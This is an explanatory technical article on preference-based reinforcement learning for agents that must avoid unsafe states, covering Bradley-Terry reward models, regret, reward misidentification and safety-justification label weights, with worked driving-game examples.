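# Preference feedback and justification feedback for training reinforcement-learning agents

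## Human feedback for agents that must avoid unsafe states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves its behaviour by acting and receiving a numerical score for what it does. Usually an engineer writes a formula for that score in advance. In preference-based reinforcement learning, people instead compare two short recordings of the agent's behaviour and pick the better one, and their choices provide the training signal. A few research groups also ask people why they chose as they did.

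A person's reason for preferring one recording of an agent over another matters most when the agent must avoid certain situations entirely, as a robot must avoid water or a car must stay off the verge. The preference alone does not show whether the agent in the rejected recording was dangerous or merely slow. Direct evidence on the effect of asking for reasons comes from a few small studies in grid worlds (boards on which an agent moves one square at a time), simulated driving, robot navigation and simulated walking machines.

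### States, actions and rewards

A simple example can introduce all the terms, that of a car that must cover track without touching the grass. Gymnasium's *Car Racing* documents a small driving game with such a car, which researchers use as a test bed. The player sees the car from above, and the program generates a new random track for each run.

The state is the situation at one moment, such as where the car is, how fast it is moving, which way it points and where the road goes. An agent may receive only part of this. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, calls what the agent receives the observation. In the driving game, the observation is a colour picture of 96 by 96 pixels, though many papers call the picture the state. An action is what the agent does next. The car has three controls, which are the accelerator, the brake and the steering, which ranges from −1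 (full left) to 1 (full right). The dynamics are the rules that determine the next state from the current state and action, for example how far the car slides when it brakes in a bend.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. Training changes the policy, and the trained policy then controls the car. Following a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. An episode is one complete run. A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory, and a clip is a segment that a person watches as a video.

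After each step the agent receives a reward, a single number r. The return is the total over the run, and the aim of training is a policy with the highest expected return. Researchers often discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a stretch of track that the car will reach ten steps from now counts about 0.35 times as much as it would if the car reached it now. The driving game's score has no discount. It drops by 0.1 every frame and rises by 1000/N for each tile the car visits, where N is the number of tiles in the track. A car that visits every tile in 732 frames therefore scores 1000 − 73.2 = 926.8.

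An unsafe state, a term that is not on the standard list, is a state that the agent must not enter. For this car, that means having its wheels on the grass. People decide which states are unsafe, and the agent starts with no information that green pixels are worse than grey ones.

### Why the reward may be missing or wrong

The game's formula shows how easily a hand-written reward can leave something out. It subtracts 100 points if the car leaves the playing field, far from the track, but has no penalty for touching the grass beside the road. A careful driver who stays on the tarmac and finishes in 732 frames scores 926.8. A careless driver who runs two wheels over the grass at every bend, but still touches each tile and finishes in 700 frames, scores 930. Training on this reward would favour the careless policy even if the optimisation worked correctly.

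An engineer who adds a penalty for driving on grass has to decide how large it should be. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) use a version of the game that gives 10 points for each new patch of track and takes off 1 for veering onto the grass or the kerb. They use this score only to evaluate trained agents, not to train them. If it were the training reward, one new patch would cancel ten penalties, so an agent could still gain points by cutting across the grass. A very large penalty can cause a different problem. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) warn that heavy penalties early in training can trap an agent in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. In the driving game, the agent could learn to stay parked because a parked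 car never touches the grass.

These difficulties arise when somebody can write the formula, which is not always possible. The game can count tiles because its designers built the track out of them. On a real road, an engineer would need sensors and software to detect progress and grass before a reward could depend on them. Karalus (2024), in *Tell me why*, calls reward design a "cumbersome and brittle process", and Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, point out that it takes expert knowledge and that a mis-specified reward does harm of its own. Some requirements are hard to express as formulas even with good sensors. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that saves travel time by passing close to people, even though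 they may find this threatening.

People who could not write down the right reward can often still tell which of two drives is better. A reward model is a learned function that scores states and actions, trained on people's choices to give higher scores to the behaviour they prefer. It can be used alongside an engineer's reward formula. Nayak and colleagues add the two, so that the formula covers reaching the goal and the reward model covers how the agent gets there.

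### Why trial and error is not acceptable

Improving the reward does not change how the agent gathers experience. In standard reinforcement learning, the agent explores by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and the rewards that follow change its policy. A driving agent is therefore penalized for touching grass only after its wheels are on it. This is harmless in a video game, because the program can restart, but Kazantzidis and colleagues observe that a physical car would have to hit a post to learn to avoid posts. Researchers call this the safe exploration problem.

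Human feedback doesn't necessarily prevent crashes, because a person who rejects a clip of a crash is rejecting something that has already happened. In *How to Train Your Agent*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2022) make a related objection to reward models. An agent that optimises against a reward model in the real environment would keep trying unsafe actions while it searched for a higher total reward. This search can be destructive even if the reward model is accurate. They therefore dropped the reward model and asked a person questions before the agent acted. In later work on driving, the same group kept the reward model and moved the search into a simulator.

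### Safety during training and safety after deployment

A method can make an agent safe during training but not after deployment, or the reverse. Safety during training covers how the agent behaves while it is still learning, such as how often a car touches the grass. Safety after deployment covers how the finished policy, or the planner that chooses the actions, behaves in the environment it was built for.

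A car that learns by trial and error on a real road, with a reward that correctly penalises driving on grass, may end up as an excellent driver and be safe in deployment, but its training is unsafe because it may leave the road hundreds of times. A car trained entirely in a world model, a simulator learned from recorded experience, damages nothing while it learns, however badly it drives. But if the people who gave feedback never made it clear that grass is off limits, the reward model may score a quick run across the verge above a slow one on the road, and the deployed car will take the verge. Kazantzidis and colleagues identify this gap in earlier work that trained agents inside simulators. Errors in the simulator are a further risk, since a manoeuvre that stays on the simulated road may leave the real one.

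An agent that trains in a simulator causes no new damage while learning, but collecting the simulator's training data may already have caused some. The world model learns from recorded experience, which needs to include some failures, or the simulator will have no basis for predicting what failure looks like. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest using past accidents or controlled ones, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers.

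Constant human supervision protects the training phase more directly, because a person can veto a dangerous action before it happens. But it is tiring, and the protection ends when the supervisor leaves unless the agent has learned from the vetoes. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues say in *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, a conference version of the driving work, that methods for safe exploration often fail to guarantee safety in both phases.

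Safety figures also differ in when they count unsafe events. The 2022 study by Kazantzidis and colleagues counts how often a grid-world agent steps into water before it has found the best route, while the driving work counts contacts with grass, potholes and other cars after training has finished. An improvement in one measure does not imply an improvement in the other.

### Preferences, justifications and explanations

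A preference is a person's choice of the better of two actions or clips, or a statement that they are equal. A justification is a reason for a preference, such as "the other clip is unsafe", which the person picks from a short list so that a program can use it without interpreting language. Explanation is a broader term that includes justifications, marked moments, named features and free text.

Suppose a person watches two clips of twenty steps each. In clip A the car stays on the road and covers five tiles. In clip B it covers seven tiles but crosses the grass from step 8 to step 11.

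| Form of answer | What the person gives |
|---|---|
| Preference alone | A is better |
| Preference with a justification | A is better, because B is unsafe |
| Preference with marked moments | A is better, and steps 8 to 11 of B decided it |
| Preference with a named feature | A is better, and distance from the grass decided it |
| Preference with free text | A is better; B cut the corner over the grass and could have spun |
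| Preference about progress, with safety labels | B makes better progress; A is safe and B is unsafe |

In the bottom row, which uses the set-up of Gong and colleagues, the preference concerns only the task, and a separate label records whether each segment is safe. The same person, with the same opinion of the two clips, now prefers B. Two preference datasets can therefore contain opposite answers for the same pair, depending on whether the question included safety.

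Standard preference learning captures which behaviour people prefer without modelling why, as Nayak and colleagues point out. Kazantzidis and colleagues illustrate their method with two pairs of driving clips. In one pair, the preferred car stays on the road while the other veers onto the grass. In the other pair, the preferred car simply travels further. Learners store a preference as a label μ, usually 1 if the person prefers the first option, 0 if the second, and 0.5 if neither. If the preferred clip comes first in each pair, both answers are stored as μ = 1, even though the person was avoiding a danger in one case and rewarding a little extra distance in the other.

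Preferences alone can still teach a reward model about safety. If clips with grass in them consistently lose, whatever else they contain, the model can learn the pattern without any stated reason. Asking for reasons may save people time, because one reason may replace several comparisons that would otherwise be needed to separate the effect of grass from speed, distance and other differences between clips. Experiments are needed to show how often this happens.

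### Three routes by which a reason enters learning

A reason has no effect on an agent until it changes some quantity in the training procedure. Researchers have used three places for it.

One way to record the reason for a preference is through the strength of the label. The label, μ, can take values from 0.5 to 1, so a program can store "A is better because B is unsafe" as 1 and "A is better because it went further" as 0.75. The reason then affects training through μ, and the rest of the procedure can stay the same. Kazantzidis and colleagues used such labels in 2022 to train a policy directly, and in the driving work they use them to train a reward model.

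Another is an extra training loss. A loss is a number that measures how far a model's outputs are from the answers it should give, and training adjusts the model to make that number small. Preference learning already has one loss, for wrong predictions about which clip people choose. An explanation can supply a second:

total loss = preference loss + α × explanation loss

where α sets how much the explanation counts. Karalus has people mark the time steps that decided their choice, and the added loss grows when the reward model's score depends mostly on other steps. Nayak and colleagues let people tick reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path", several at once if they like, and train the reward model to predict the ticked reasons as well as the choice. The preference label itself stays at 0 or 1.

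The remaining route is to treat safety as a separate constraint on the policy rather than as part of the score the agent maximises, as in constrained reinforcement learning, which seeks the highest return among policies whose expected cost stays under a limit. Gong and colleagues build their constraint from the safe and unsafe labels in the last row of the table. Such a label is not strictly a reason for a preference, since it describes one clip and does not depend on a comparison. It belongs with the other two because it gives the same information, that the problem was the grass and not the speed.

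When a single score combines the task and safety, enough time on the track can in principle outweigh a little time on the grass, however strong the labels were. A constraint prevents this trade-off if the learner has correctly distinguished safe from unsafe states. But somebody must separate the task from safety before learning begins. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) objects to this requirement, arguing that real preferences reflect an unknown mixture of objectives that people do not separate for the learner.

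Most studies compare a preference plus a reason with a preference alone. Nayak and colleagues train a reward model with and without the reason loss. Karalus adds marked steps to an existing preference method and compares the result with the unmodified method. These comparisons can show whether adding a reason helps, but not whether it would be better to collect reasons without preferences, which almost nobody has tried.

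The driving work comes closest. A person first answers whether each clip is safe, and chooses between them only if both are. When only one clip is safe, the program automatically records a preference for that clip, so the justification replaces the choice for those pairs.

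## What a pairwise preference teaches a reward model

Most methods that learn a reward from preferences follow a recipe that Christiano, Leike and colleagues set out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Earlier researchers had trained agents on people's rankings, but mostly in small problems or with hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to simulated robots and Atari games, using neural networks for both the reward model and the policy.

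### From two clips to a trained agent

In the two twenty-step driving clips from earlier, A stays on the road throughout and B is on the grass from step 8 to step 11. The reward model scores every step, and the learner adds up each clip's twenty scores to get its partial return, R. Suppose that early in training R is 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B.

The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, converts the two sums into a probability that a person will choose clip A:

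P(A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Here exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, so P(A) = 7.39 / 10.11 = 0.73. Only the difference between the sums matters, so sums of 12 and 11 would give the same probability. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

The learner then compares the prediction with the person's actual choice, using the cross-entropy loss:

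loss = −[μ ln P(A) + (1 − μ) ln(1 − P(A))]

If the person chose A, the label μ is 1 and the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If they had chosen B, μ would be 0 and the loss would be −ln 0.27 = 1.31, because the model gave that choice a low probability.

Training changes the scores to reduce the loss. For a choice of A, the slope of the loss is P(A) − μ = −0.27 with respect to R_A and +0.27 with respect to R_B. Suppose for simplicity that the model stores a separate score for each step and one update moves each score by 0.05 times the slope. Every step of clip A then gains about 0.013, and every step of clip B loses the same amount. The sums become 2.27 and 0.73, and P(A) rises to 0.82. A real reward model is a neural network that shares its parameters between steps, so each update also changes the scores of similar states in clips that nobody has compared.

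The last stage is ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score in place of the environment's reward. Christiano and colleagues ran all the stages at the same time. While the agent trained, a program cut clips of one or two seconds from its behaviour and sent pairs of them to a person, who usually answered in three to five seconds, so the reward model kept learning from recent behaviour. When they collected all the labels at the start instead, the results were poor. An agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

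### What the answer leaves out

In the update above, each step on the grass lost exactly as much as each step on the tarmac, because the label covers the whole clip and does not single out the moment that decided the choice. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, describes such feedback as potentially very sparse for this reason. Over many comparisons the model can still isolate the grass, because steps on tarmac also appear in clips that win, and their gains and losses roughly cancel. Shorter clips would leave fewer steps that could have decided the choice, but Christiano and colleagues found that people took a while just to understand a short clip, and that single frames would have needed many more comparisons for the same result.

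Identifying the right steps would not show which of their features mattered. While clip B's car was on the grass, it may also have been going fast and turning hard. If the car in the recorded clips leaves the road only in sharp bends, a model that penalises hard steering can predict the labels as well as one that penalises grass. But the steering model would not penalise a car that drifts onto the verge on a straight. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites a similar confusion from ordinary reinforcement learning. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always on the right, so agents could learn to run right instead of to get the coin.

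A preference also gives only the order of two clips (ordinal information), not how much worse the losing clip was (cardinal information). *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses a gamble to show why an agent may need the size of the difference. A safe action always gives 0. A risky action gives a prize half the time and loses 10 the other half. A person who compares outcomes without mistakes will rank the prize above the safe result, and the safe result above the loss, whether the prize is worth 9 or 11. But the risky action is better on average only if the prize is worth more than 10. If the loss stands for a car on the grass, the agent can learn from these rankings that grass is the worst outcome, but not how much risk of it to accept.

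People's inconsistency in comparing two clips gives some information about how much better one is than the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose the worse clip 27% of the time when the clips' total rewards differ by 1, and 12% of the time when they differ by 2. This works badly for large differences, which dangerous behaviour ought to produce. People would choose the worse clip about once in 150 comparisons at a difference of 5 and about once in 22,000 at a difference of 10, and ordinary mistakes hide rates that low. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which alone would make them choose the worse clip in 5% of comparisons, however bad it is.

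Labels of 0 and 1 don't specify how far apart the two clips' reward sums should be, but training on them produces a gap anyway. Bai, Zhao and colleagues point out in *STAR* (2025) that when μ = 1, the loss keeps falling as this gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. The size of the gap therefore depends on things like when training stops, rather than on how dangerous the losing clip was. Bai and colleagues replace the 1 with 1 − ε for a small ε, which makes the best gap ln((1 − ε)/ε), or about 2.2 for ε = 0.1. This keeps the gap from growing without limit, but the target is the same for every pair, whether the losing car left the road or was merely slow. The graded labels of Kazantzidis and colleagues vary the target with the person's reason.

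Comparisons do not fix the zero point of the reward scale either. Adding the same constant to every step's reward leaves the predicted preferences between clips of equal length unchanged, but the best policy may change. Knox and colleagues give the example of an agent that loses a point at every step until it reaches a goal, and so hurries there. If it gets two more points per step, it does best to avoid the goal forever. Subtracting a constant matters for safety in any task where a crash ends the episode, since an agent that scores below zero at every step may do best to crash early. Fixed-length episodes remove the problem. Christiano and colleagues used them, but they did so because early endings would have revealed information about the task.

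This matters more for unsafe states than for ordinary differences in quality. Progress along the track differs in almost every pair of clips, so almost every answer gives information about it. If the car touches grass in 2% of clips, 700 comparisons (1,400 clips) contain about 28 such clips, and each contact may last only a few steps. Collecting new comparisons during training does not fully solve this, because the car may touch grass in fewer clips as the policy improves.

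### A clip that stops just before a crash

Knox and colleagues also object to the partial return itself, because it ignores where a clip ends. They describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car starts safe, and the clip ends just before it crashes into the wall. In the other, the car starts close to crashing and escapes with a scrape.

Suppose, for example, that a crash subtracts 50 points, a scrape subtracts 1, and a car that is out of danger earns an average of 10 points over the rest of its drive. The clip that stops before the crash has a partial return of 0, and the clip with the scrape has −1. The Bradley-Terry model therefore gives a probability of 0.73 that a person prefers the clip of the car about to hit the wall.

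Their alternative scores a clip by its regret, which measures how far the driving fell short of the best possible driving. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V*(start) − (R + V*(end))

where V* is the return that an ideal driver would get from that state onwards. For the car heading into the wall, regret is 10 − (0 − 50) = 60. For the car that escapes, an ideal driver would also have taken the scrape, so V*(start) is 9 and regret is 9 − (−1 + 10) = 0. The regret model puts negated regrets into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of partial returns, and the escape wins almost with certainty.

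A learner that uses partial returns can fit a person's choice of the escape only by lowering the rewards of steps on which nothing bad has happened yet, relative to those of the escape. The learned numbers then mix the reward for a step with a forecast of what follows it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mix-up. An action's advantage is its expected return minus that of the best action, so regret is advantage with the sign reversed. The mix-up is not always harmful. Christiano and colleagues found that some of their agents slightly outperformed agents trained on the true reward, possibly, they suggest, because the learned reward credited behaviour leading up to success.

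Regret also helps with the gamble. Someone who judges decisions rather than outcomes will prefer the risky action when the prize is worth 11, even in a clip where it loses, and the safe action when the prize is worth 9. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited preferences of this kind, covering every possible pair, are enough to recover a reward with the right optimal policies, and that preferences based on partial return are not always enough. But the regret model only changes how the person's one-word answer is interpreted. The answer contains no more information about which moment or feature was decisive.

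To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people about a delivery van in a grid world. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. On preferences held back from training, the average loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for partial return, against 0.69 for guessing. The regret model also led to near-optimal policies more often when trained on only about 18 to 90 preferences. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies. The study is a somewhat generous test of safety, because the researchers discarded data from anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. It was also generous to partial return, because they had collected some of the pairs only to help that model, which did worse than a random policy without them.

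Regret is hard to compute during learning because it depends on V* under a reward that changes with every update, and Knox and colleagues had to approximate it. The regret model also assumes that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) say that partial return remains appealing because it is simpler to use and so much research builds on it. They tried to make people's answers fit whichever preference model the learner uses. Showing people each clip's partial return or regret worked, and so did teaching them to calculate it. When they taught people in one game and then asked for preferences in another, the training carried over for partial return but not for regret, possibly because the harder calculation had tired people out. Rewording the question had an effect only in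 some settings.

These results matter for questions about danger. If a car overtakes on a blind bend and happens to meet nobody, the outcome is good but the decision was bad. Unless the question makes clear which to judge, a person's preference doesn't show which one they judged.

### Accurate predictions from a wrong reward

A reward model can predict people's choices very well and still produce terrible behaviour. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this on simulated robots. In Reacher an arm must touch a target, in Feeding a robot brings food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, they recorded 324 runs, from expert performance to completely random movement, and a simulated labeller compared every pair, giving 52,326 preferences. They trained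 a reward model on these preferences, then trained one policy on the reward model and, for comparison, another on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failing policy a higher total than the successful one, so poor policy training does not explain the failures. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, where a reward model does well on held-out comparisons but a policy that maximises it does badly on the true reward.

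The robots' behaviour shows where the models went wrong. In the Feeding recordings, the spoon nearly always approached from the front, so the model could learn to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller absolute distance. Signed distance keeps falling past zero, and the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the Reacher recordings, high speed and high reward happened to be slightly correlated, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Both policies reached states missing from the comparisons. The accuracy figures could not reveal this problem because the test pairs came from the same kind of recordings as the training pairs.

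When the Feeding model could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and success fell from 97% to 4%. Training with either of two imperfect simulated labellers also produced far worse policies than training with perfect labels, even though accuracy on new pairs was at least as high. One labeller chose according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities and so mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. The other skipped every pair in which both runs were bad. It is natural for a person to skip a pair of crashes, but then the model never learns which crash was worse.

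Tien and colleagues tried several remedies. Increasing the number of preferences from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in Feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in Reacher. Neither larger networks nor a penalty for straying from the recorded behaviour reliably helped. In a preliminary test, they labelled new behaviour from the latest policy over 50 rounds, but the misidentification remained. Christiano and colleagues had more encouraging results with continuing queries, though on different tasks. In an additional task, HalfCheetah, the larger datasets produced a roughly correct reward. The true reward in that task depends essentially on one feature, forward speed, which was given directly to the model.

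None of these tasks has a forbidden state like the grass, and no person gave any of the labels, so the study is indirect evidence about unsafe states. It does support asking people for more than a choice. In Itch Scratching, success rose sharply once the model received an extra input marking whether a scratch had occurred, even though the model could in principle have worked this out from its other inputs. In Reacher, removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds helped a great deal. Tien and colleagues suggest asking people, where possible, which features matter. But they supplied this knowledge through the model's inputs, not as reasons attached to pairs of clips. Reasons would have done little to prevent the Feeding error, since almost no recording showed a spoon behind the head for anyone to object to.

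### Fewer labels without asking for reasons

Preferences alone can teach an agent a lot. Christiano and colleagues trained eight simulated robots with 700 human comparisons each, and the robots performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, agents improved on most of the seven games but never got past the first level of Qbert. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

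Some of the robot tasks required agents to learn to avoid falling. The standard versions of these tasks end an episode when the robot falls over, but Christiano and colleagues replaced this rule with a penalty in the true reward. The agents never saw that reward, so they had to learn from people's choices that falling was bad. Untrained walking robots presumably fall often, though, so people would have seen many more examples of falling than of a rare danger.

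Leaving out how much better one clip is than another doesn't always hurt the reward model. In one test, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on the exact total reward of each clip instead of on comparisons. This worked much worse on the robot tasks, probably because the totals varied so widely in scale that they were hard to predict. On Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

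Later researchers reduced the number of labels further without asking people for anything extra, so any saving from justifications has to be compared with theirs. A standard reward model scores each step without accounting for what happens next. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2023) therefore also trains part of the reward model to predict an encoded version of the next state from the current state and action. This needs no human labels, so it can use every step the agent has taken. The part that predicts preferences then builds on what the network has learned about the consequences of actions. A model trained this way might treat two different manoeuvres that both end on the grass as similar, even if people had only compared clips of one.

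Two variants of REED were tested on top of PEBBLE, an earlier preference-based method. The scores below are averages over ten runs with a simulated labeller that makes no mistakes. A score of 1.00 means the agent earned as much return as one trained on the true reward.

| Task | PEBBLE, 500 labels | PEBBLE, 50 labels | REED, 50 labels (two variants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.66 and 0.62 |
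| Quadruped-walk | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.65 and 0.31 |
| Cheetah-run | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.63 and 0.70 |

Metcalf and colleagues claim the same performance with a tenth of the labels. On these averages, the better variant achieves this for the quadruped, comes close for the walker and falls short for the cheetah. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of around 0.2. On two robot-arm tasks, with budgets of 2,500 and 10,000 labels, one variant failed completely.

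Bai and colleagues reduce the need for labels differently, by limiting how far the agent can exploit errors in a reward model trained on little data. Their method, STAR, combines the softened labels described earlier with a cautious estimate of each action's value, based only on actions the agent has already recorded. The method penalizes the policy for departing from that estimate. This discourages unfamiliar actions, which are not necessarily unsafe. Like Metcalf and colleagues, they measured task performance rather than contact with unsafe states.

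Across six tasks, STAR averaged 94% of the score of an agent trained on the true reward, while the best earlier method tested averaged 70%. The labeller was simulated and gave between 100 and 4,000 labels, depending on the task. Both parts of STAR contributed. On Cheetah Run, with 100 labels, the return was 714 for the full method, 609 without softened labels, 580 without the cautious estimate and 492 without either.

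STAR's advantage was much smaller with real people's preferences and a fixed set of recordings. It scored 58.7 on maze tasks, against 55.9 for the best competing preference method, and 91.5 against 88.7 on locomotion. On robot-arm tasks it came second, with 77.0 against 79.3. Bai and colleagues also trained four new skills from 50 human answers each. One was a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot, for which Christiano and colleagues had used 900 answers. However, neither group reports a score for how well the robot performed it.

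## How a safety justification strengthens a preference label

STAR softens every preference label by the same amount. Kazantzidis and colleagues soften a label only when the choice had nothing to do with danger, so a choice between a safe clip and an unsafe one keeps the strongest label. A softer label trains the reward model to predict a smaller difference between the two clips' rewards, so the model learns to give progress less weight than safety.

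### From answers to labels

The rule uses two justification weights, both above 0.5 and at most 1. The safety weight, w_s, applies when exactly one clip is unsafe. The default weight, w_def, applies when both clips are safe and the person prefers one for another reason, such as the distance covered. The usual settings are w_s = 1 and w_def = 0.75. In the table, "Not asked" marks the pairs that the person's safety answers already settle.

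| First clip | Second clip | Preferred clip | Label μ | Value with the usual weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | Not asked | w_s | 1 |
| Unsafe | Safe | Not asked | 1 − w_s | 0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Not asked | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Safe | Safe | First | w_def | 0.75 |
| Safe | Safe | Second | 1 − w_def | 0.25 |
| Safe | Safe | Equal | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Kazantzidis and colleagues introduced the same five values in 2022 for pairs of actions in a grid world. The person chose one action from each pair and added a warning if at least one of them would kill the agent.

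In the earlier pair of driving clips, A stays on the road and B crosses the grass, so the label is 1. If B had covered its seven tiles without leaving the road, the person would presumably have preferred it to A, which covered five, and the label would have been 0.25. Plain preferences would have given 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The justification therefore leaves the label for the dangerous pair unchanged and weakens the label for the safe pair, so the safety preference is stronger only by comparison. Kazantzidis and colleagues note that if both weights are 1, the rule gives the same labels as plain preferences with an "equal" option.

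When both clips are unsafe, the label of 0.5 doesn't record which one was worse. A car that touches the verge for a single step counts the same as one that drives along it for the whole clip. The label also doesn't record that both clips were unsafe, because two equally good clips get 0.5 as well. Only the difference between the clips' total predicted rewards matters, so a model that gives both clips a high reward fits this label as well as one that gives both a low reward.

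A label of 0.5 can even weaken what the model has already learned about danger. For example, a model might score each step on the grass at −0.5 and every other step at 0. If one clip touches the grass for one step and another for twelve, their sums are −0.5 and −6, and the model gives a probability of 99.6% that a person prefers the first clip. The label of 0.5 then pulls the two sums together with a slope of about 0.5, which is as strong as the pull with which a safety label separates two clips that the model scores equally. Enough such pairs would make the model penalize long stretches on the grass less.

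Kazantzidis and colleagues recognised one version of this problem. If one car drives onto the grass while the other comes back off it, both clips are unsafe, but the person skips the pair because an "equal" label could mislead the reward model. The pair still gets an "equal" label of 0.5 if the second car instead stays on the grass throughout.

### The reward gap behind each weight

The effect of a weight on the reward follows from the loss. Kazantzidis and colleagues do not give this calculation, but it needs only the formulas they use. Let d be the reward gap, the preferred clip's summed reward minus the other clip's, and let P be the predicted probability of the preferred clip. Under the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), equal this gap, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) states. Training adjusts the predicted probabilities until they match the labels, as *The Principles of Diffusion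 Models* (2025) describes, so the model fits a label w exactly when

d = ln(w / (1 − w))

This is the formula for STAR's softened labels, with w in place of 1 − ε.

| Label w | Reward gap that fits it | Size relative to the gap for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 2.68 |
| 0.98 | 3.89 | 3.54 |
| 1 | No finite gap | – |

With the usual weights, training on an ordinary preference therefore moves the gap toward 1.10, while training on a safety preference keeps widening it. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, make the same objection to labels of 1 when training language models. They work in the opposite direction, calculating the label from ratings of how much better one answer is than the other. On a test of how well models recognise better answers, their larger model's average rose from 73.0 with ordinary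 labels to 75.6 with graded ones, but its score on safety questions fell from 73.7 to 71.1. The ratings covered qualities such as helpfulness and did not single out danger as a justification does.

In practice the gap stays finite even with a label of 1, because training stops at some point and the same network must also fit other pairs. The code may also limit the gap. Kazantzidis and colleagues adapted the reward model of *PEBBLE* (2021), which uses a tanh function to keep its output between −1 and 1. If the driving version kept this bound, the predicted returns of two twenty-step clips could differ by at most 40. The gaps that matter to the agent may be much smaller. In one planning decision that Kazantzidis and colleagues report, the predicted returns of fifteen candidate plans, each fifteen steps long, range from −1.55 to 0.80. This difference of 2.35 corresponds to a predicted preference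 of 91% for the highest-scoring plan over the lowest.

The reward gap is also very sensitive to small changes in labels near 1. Raising a label from 0.75 to 0.76 adds 0.05 to the gap, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends comparing options that are fairly close in reward, because small errors in a probability near 1 become large errors in the estimated reward. Comparing a safe clip with a crash goes against this advice, since the two are very far apart in reward.

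These weights have a different meaning from most soft labels. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), a label of 0.7 means that people would prefer the first option an estimated 70% of the time, for example because 70% of raters chose it. The designer instead chooses a default weight of 0.75 to set a priority between people's reasons, and gives up some accuracy about their choices. Nearly everyone may prefer the car that goes further, but the label trains the model to predict that a quarter of people would choose the other one.

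Using a fixed label for each reason also produces inconsistent targets. Suppose three safe clips cover three, five and seven tiles. Each comparison gets a label of 0.75, so the target reward gap is 1.10 for every pair. No set of rewards can meet all three targets, because two gaps of 1.10 between neighbours put 2.20 between the first and third clips. With one comparison of each pair, the loss is lowest when the gaps are about 0.76 between neighbours and 1.51 between the extremes. The exact gaps in the table therefore apply to single pairs, and a reward model trained on hundreds of pairs can only approximate them.

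### The theorem and its proof

Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that reward models trained with safety justifications prioritise safe behaviour over other performance objectives. They assume that the safety label, w_s, is greater than the default label, w_def, and that both are above 0.5. The proof splits the loss into two sums, one over comparisons with at least one unsafe clip and the other over comparisons with two safe clips. Because safety labels lie further from 0.5, they produce larger gradients when the model's predictions are uncertain. Safety choices therefore influence the model more, as if they carried extra weight in training.

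The size of the gradient is |P − μ|, which is easy to check. For the usual weights:

| Predicted probability of the preferred clip | Gradient size, safety label 1 | Gradient size, default label 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

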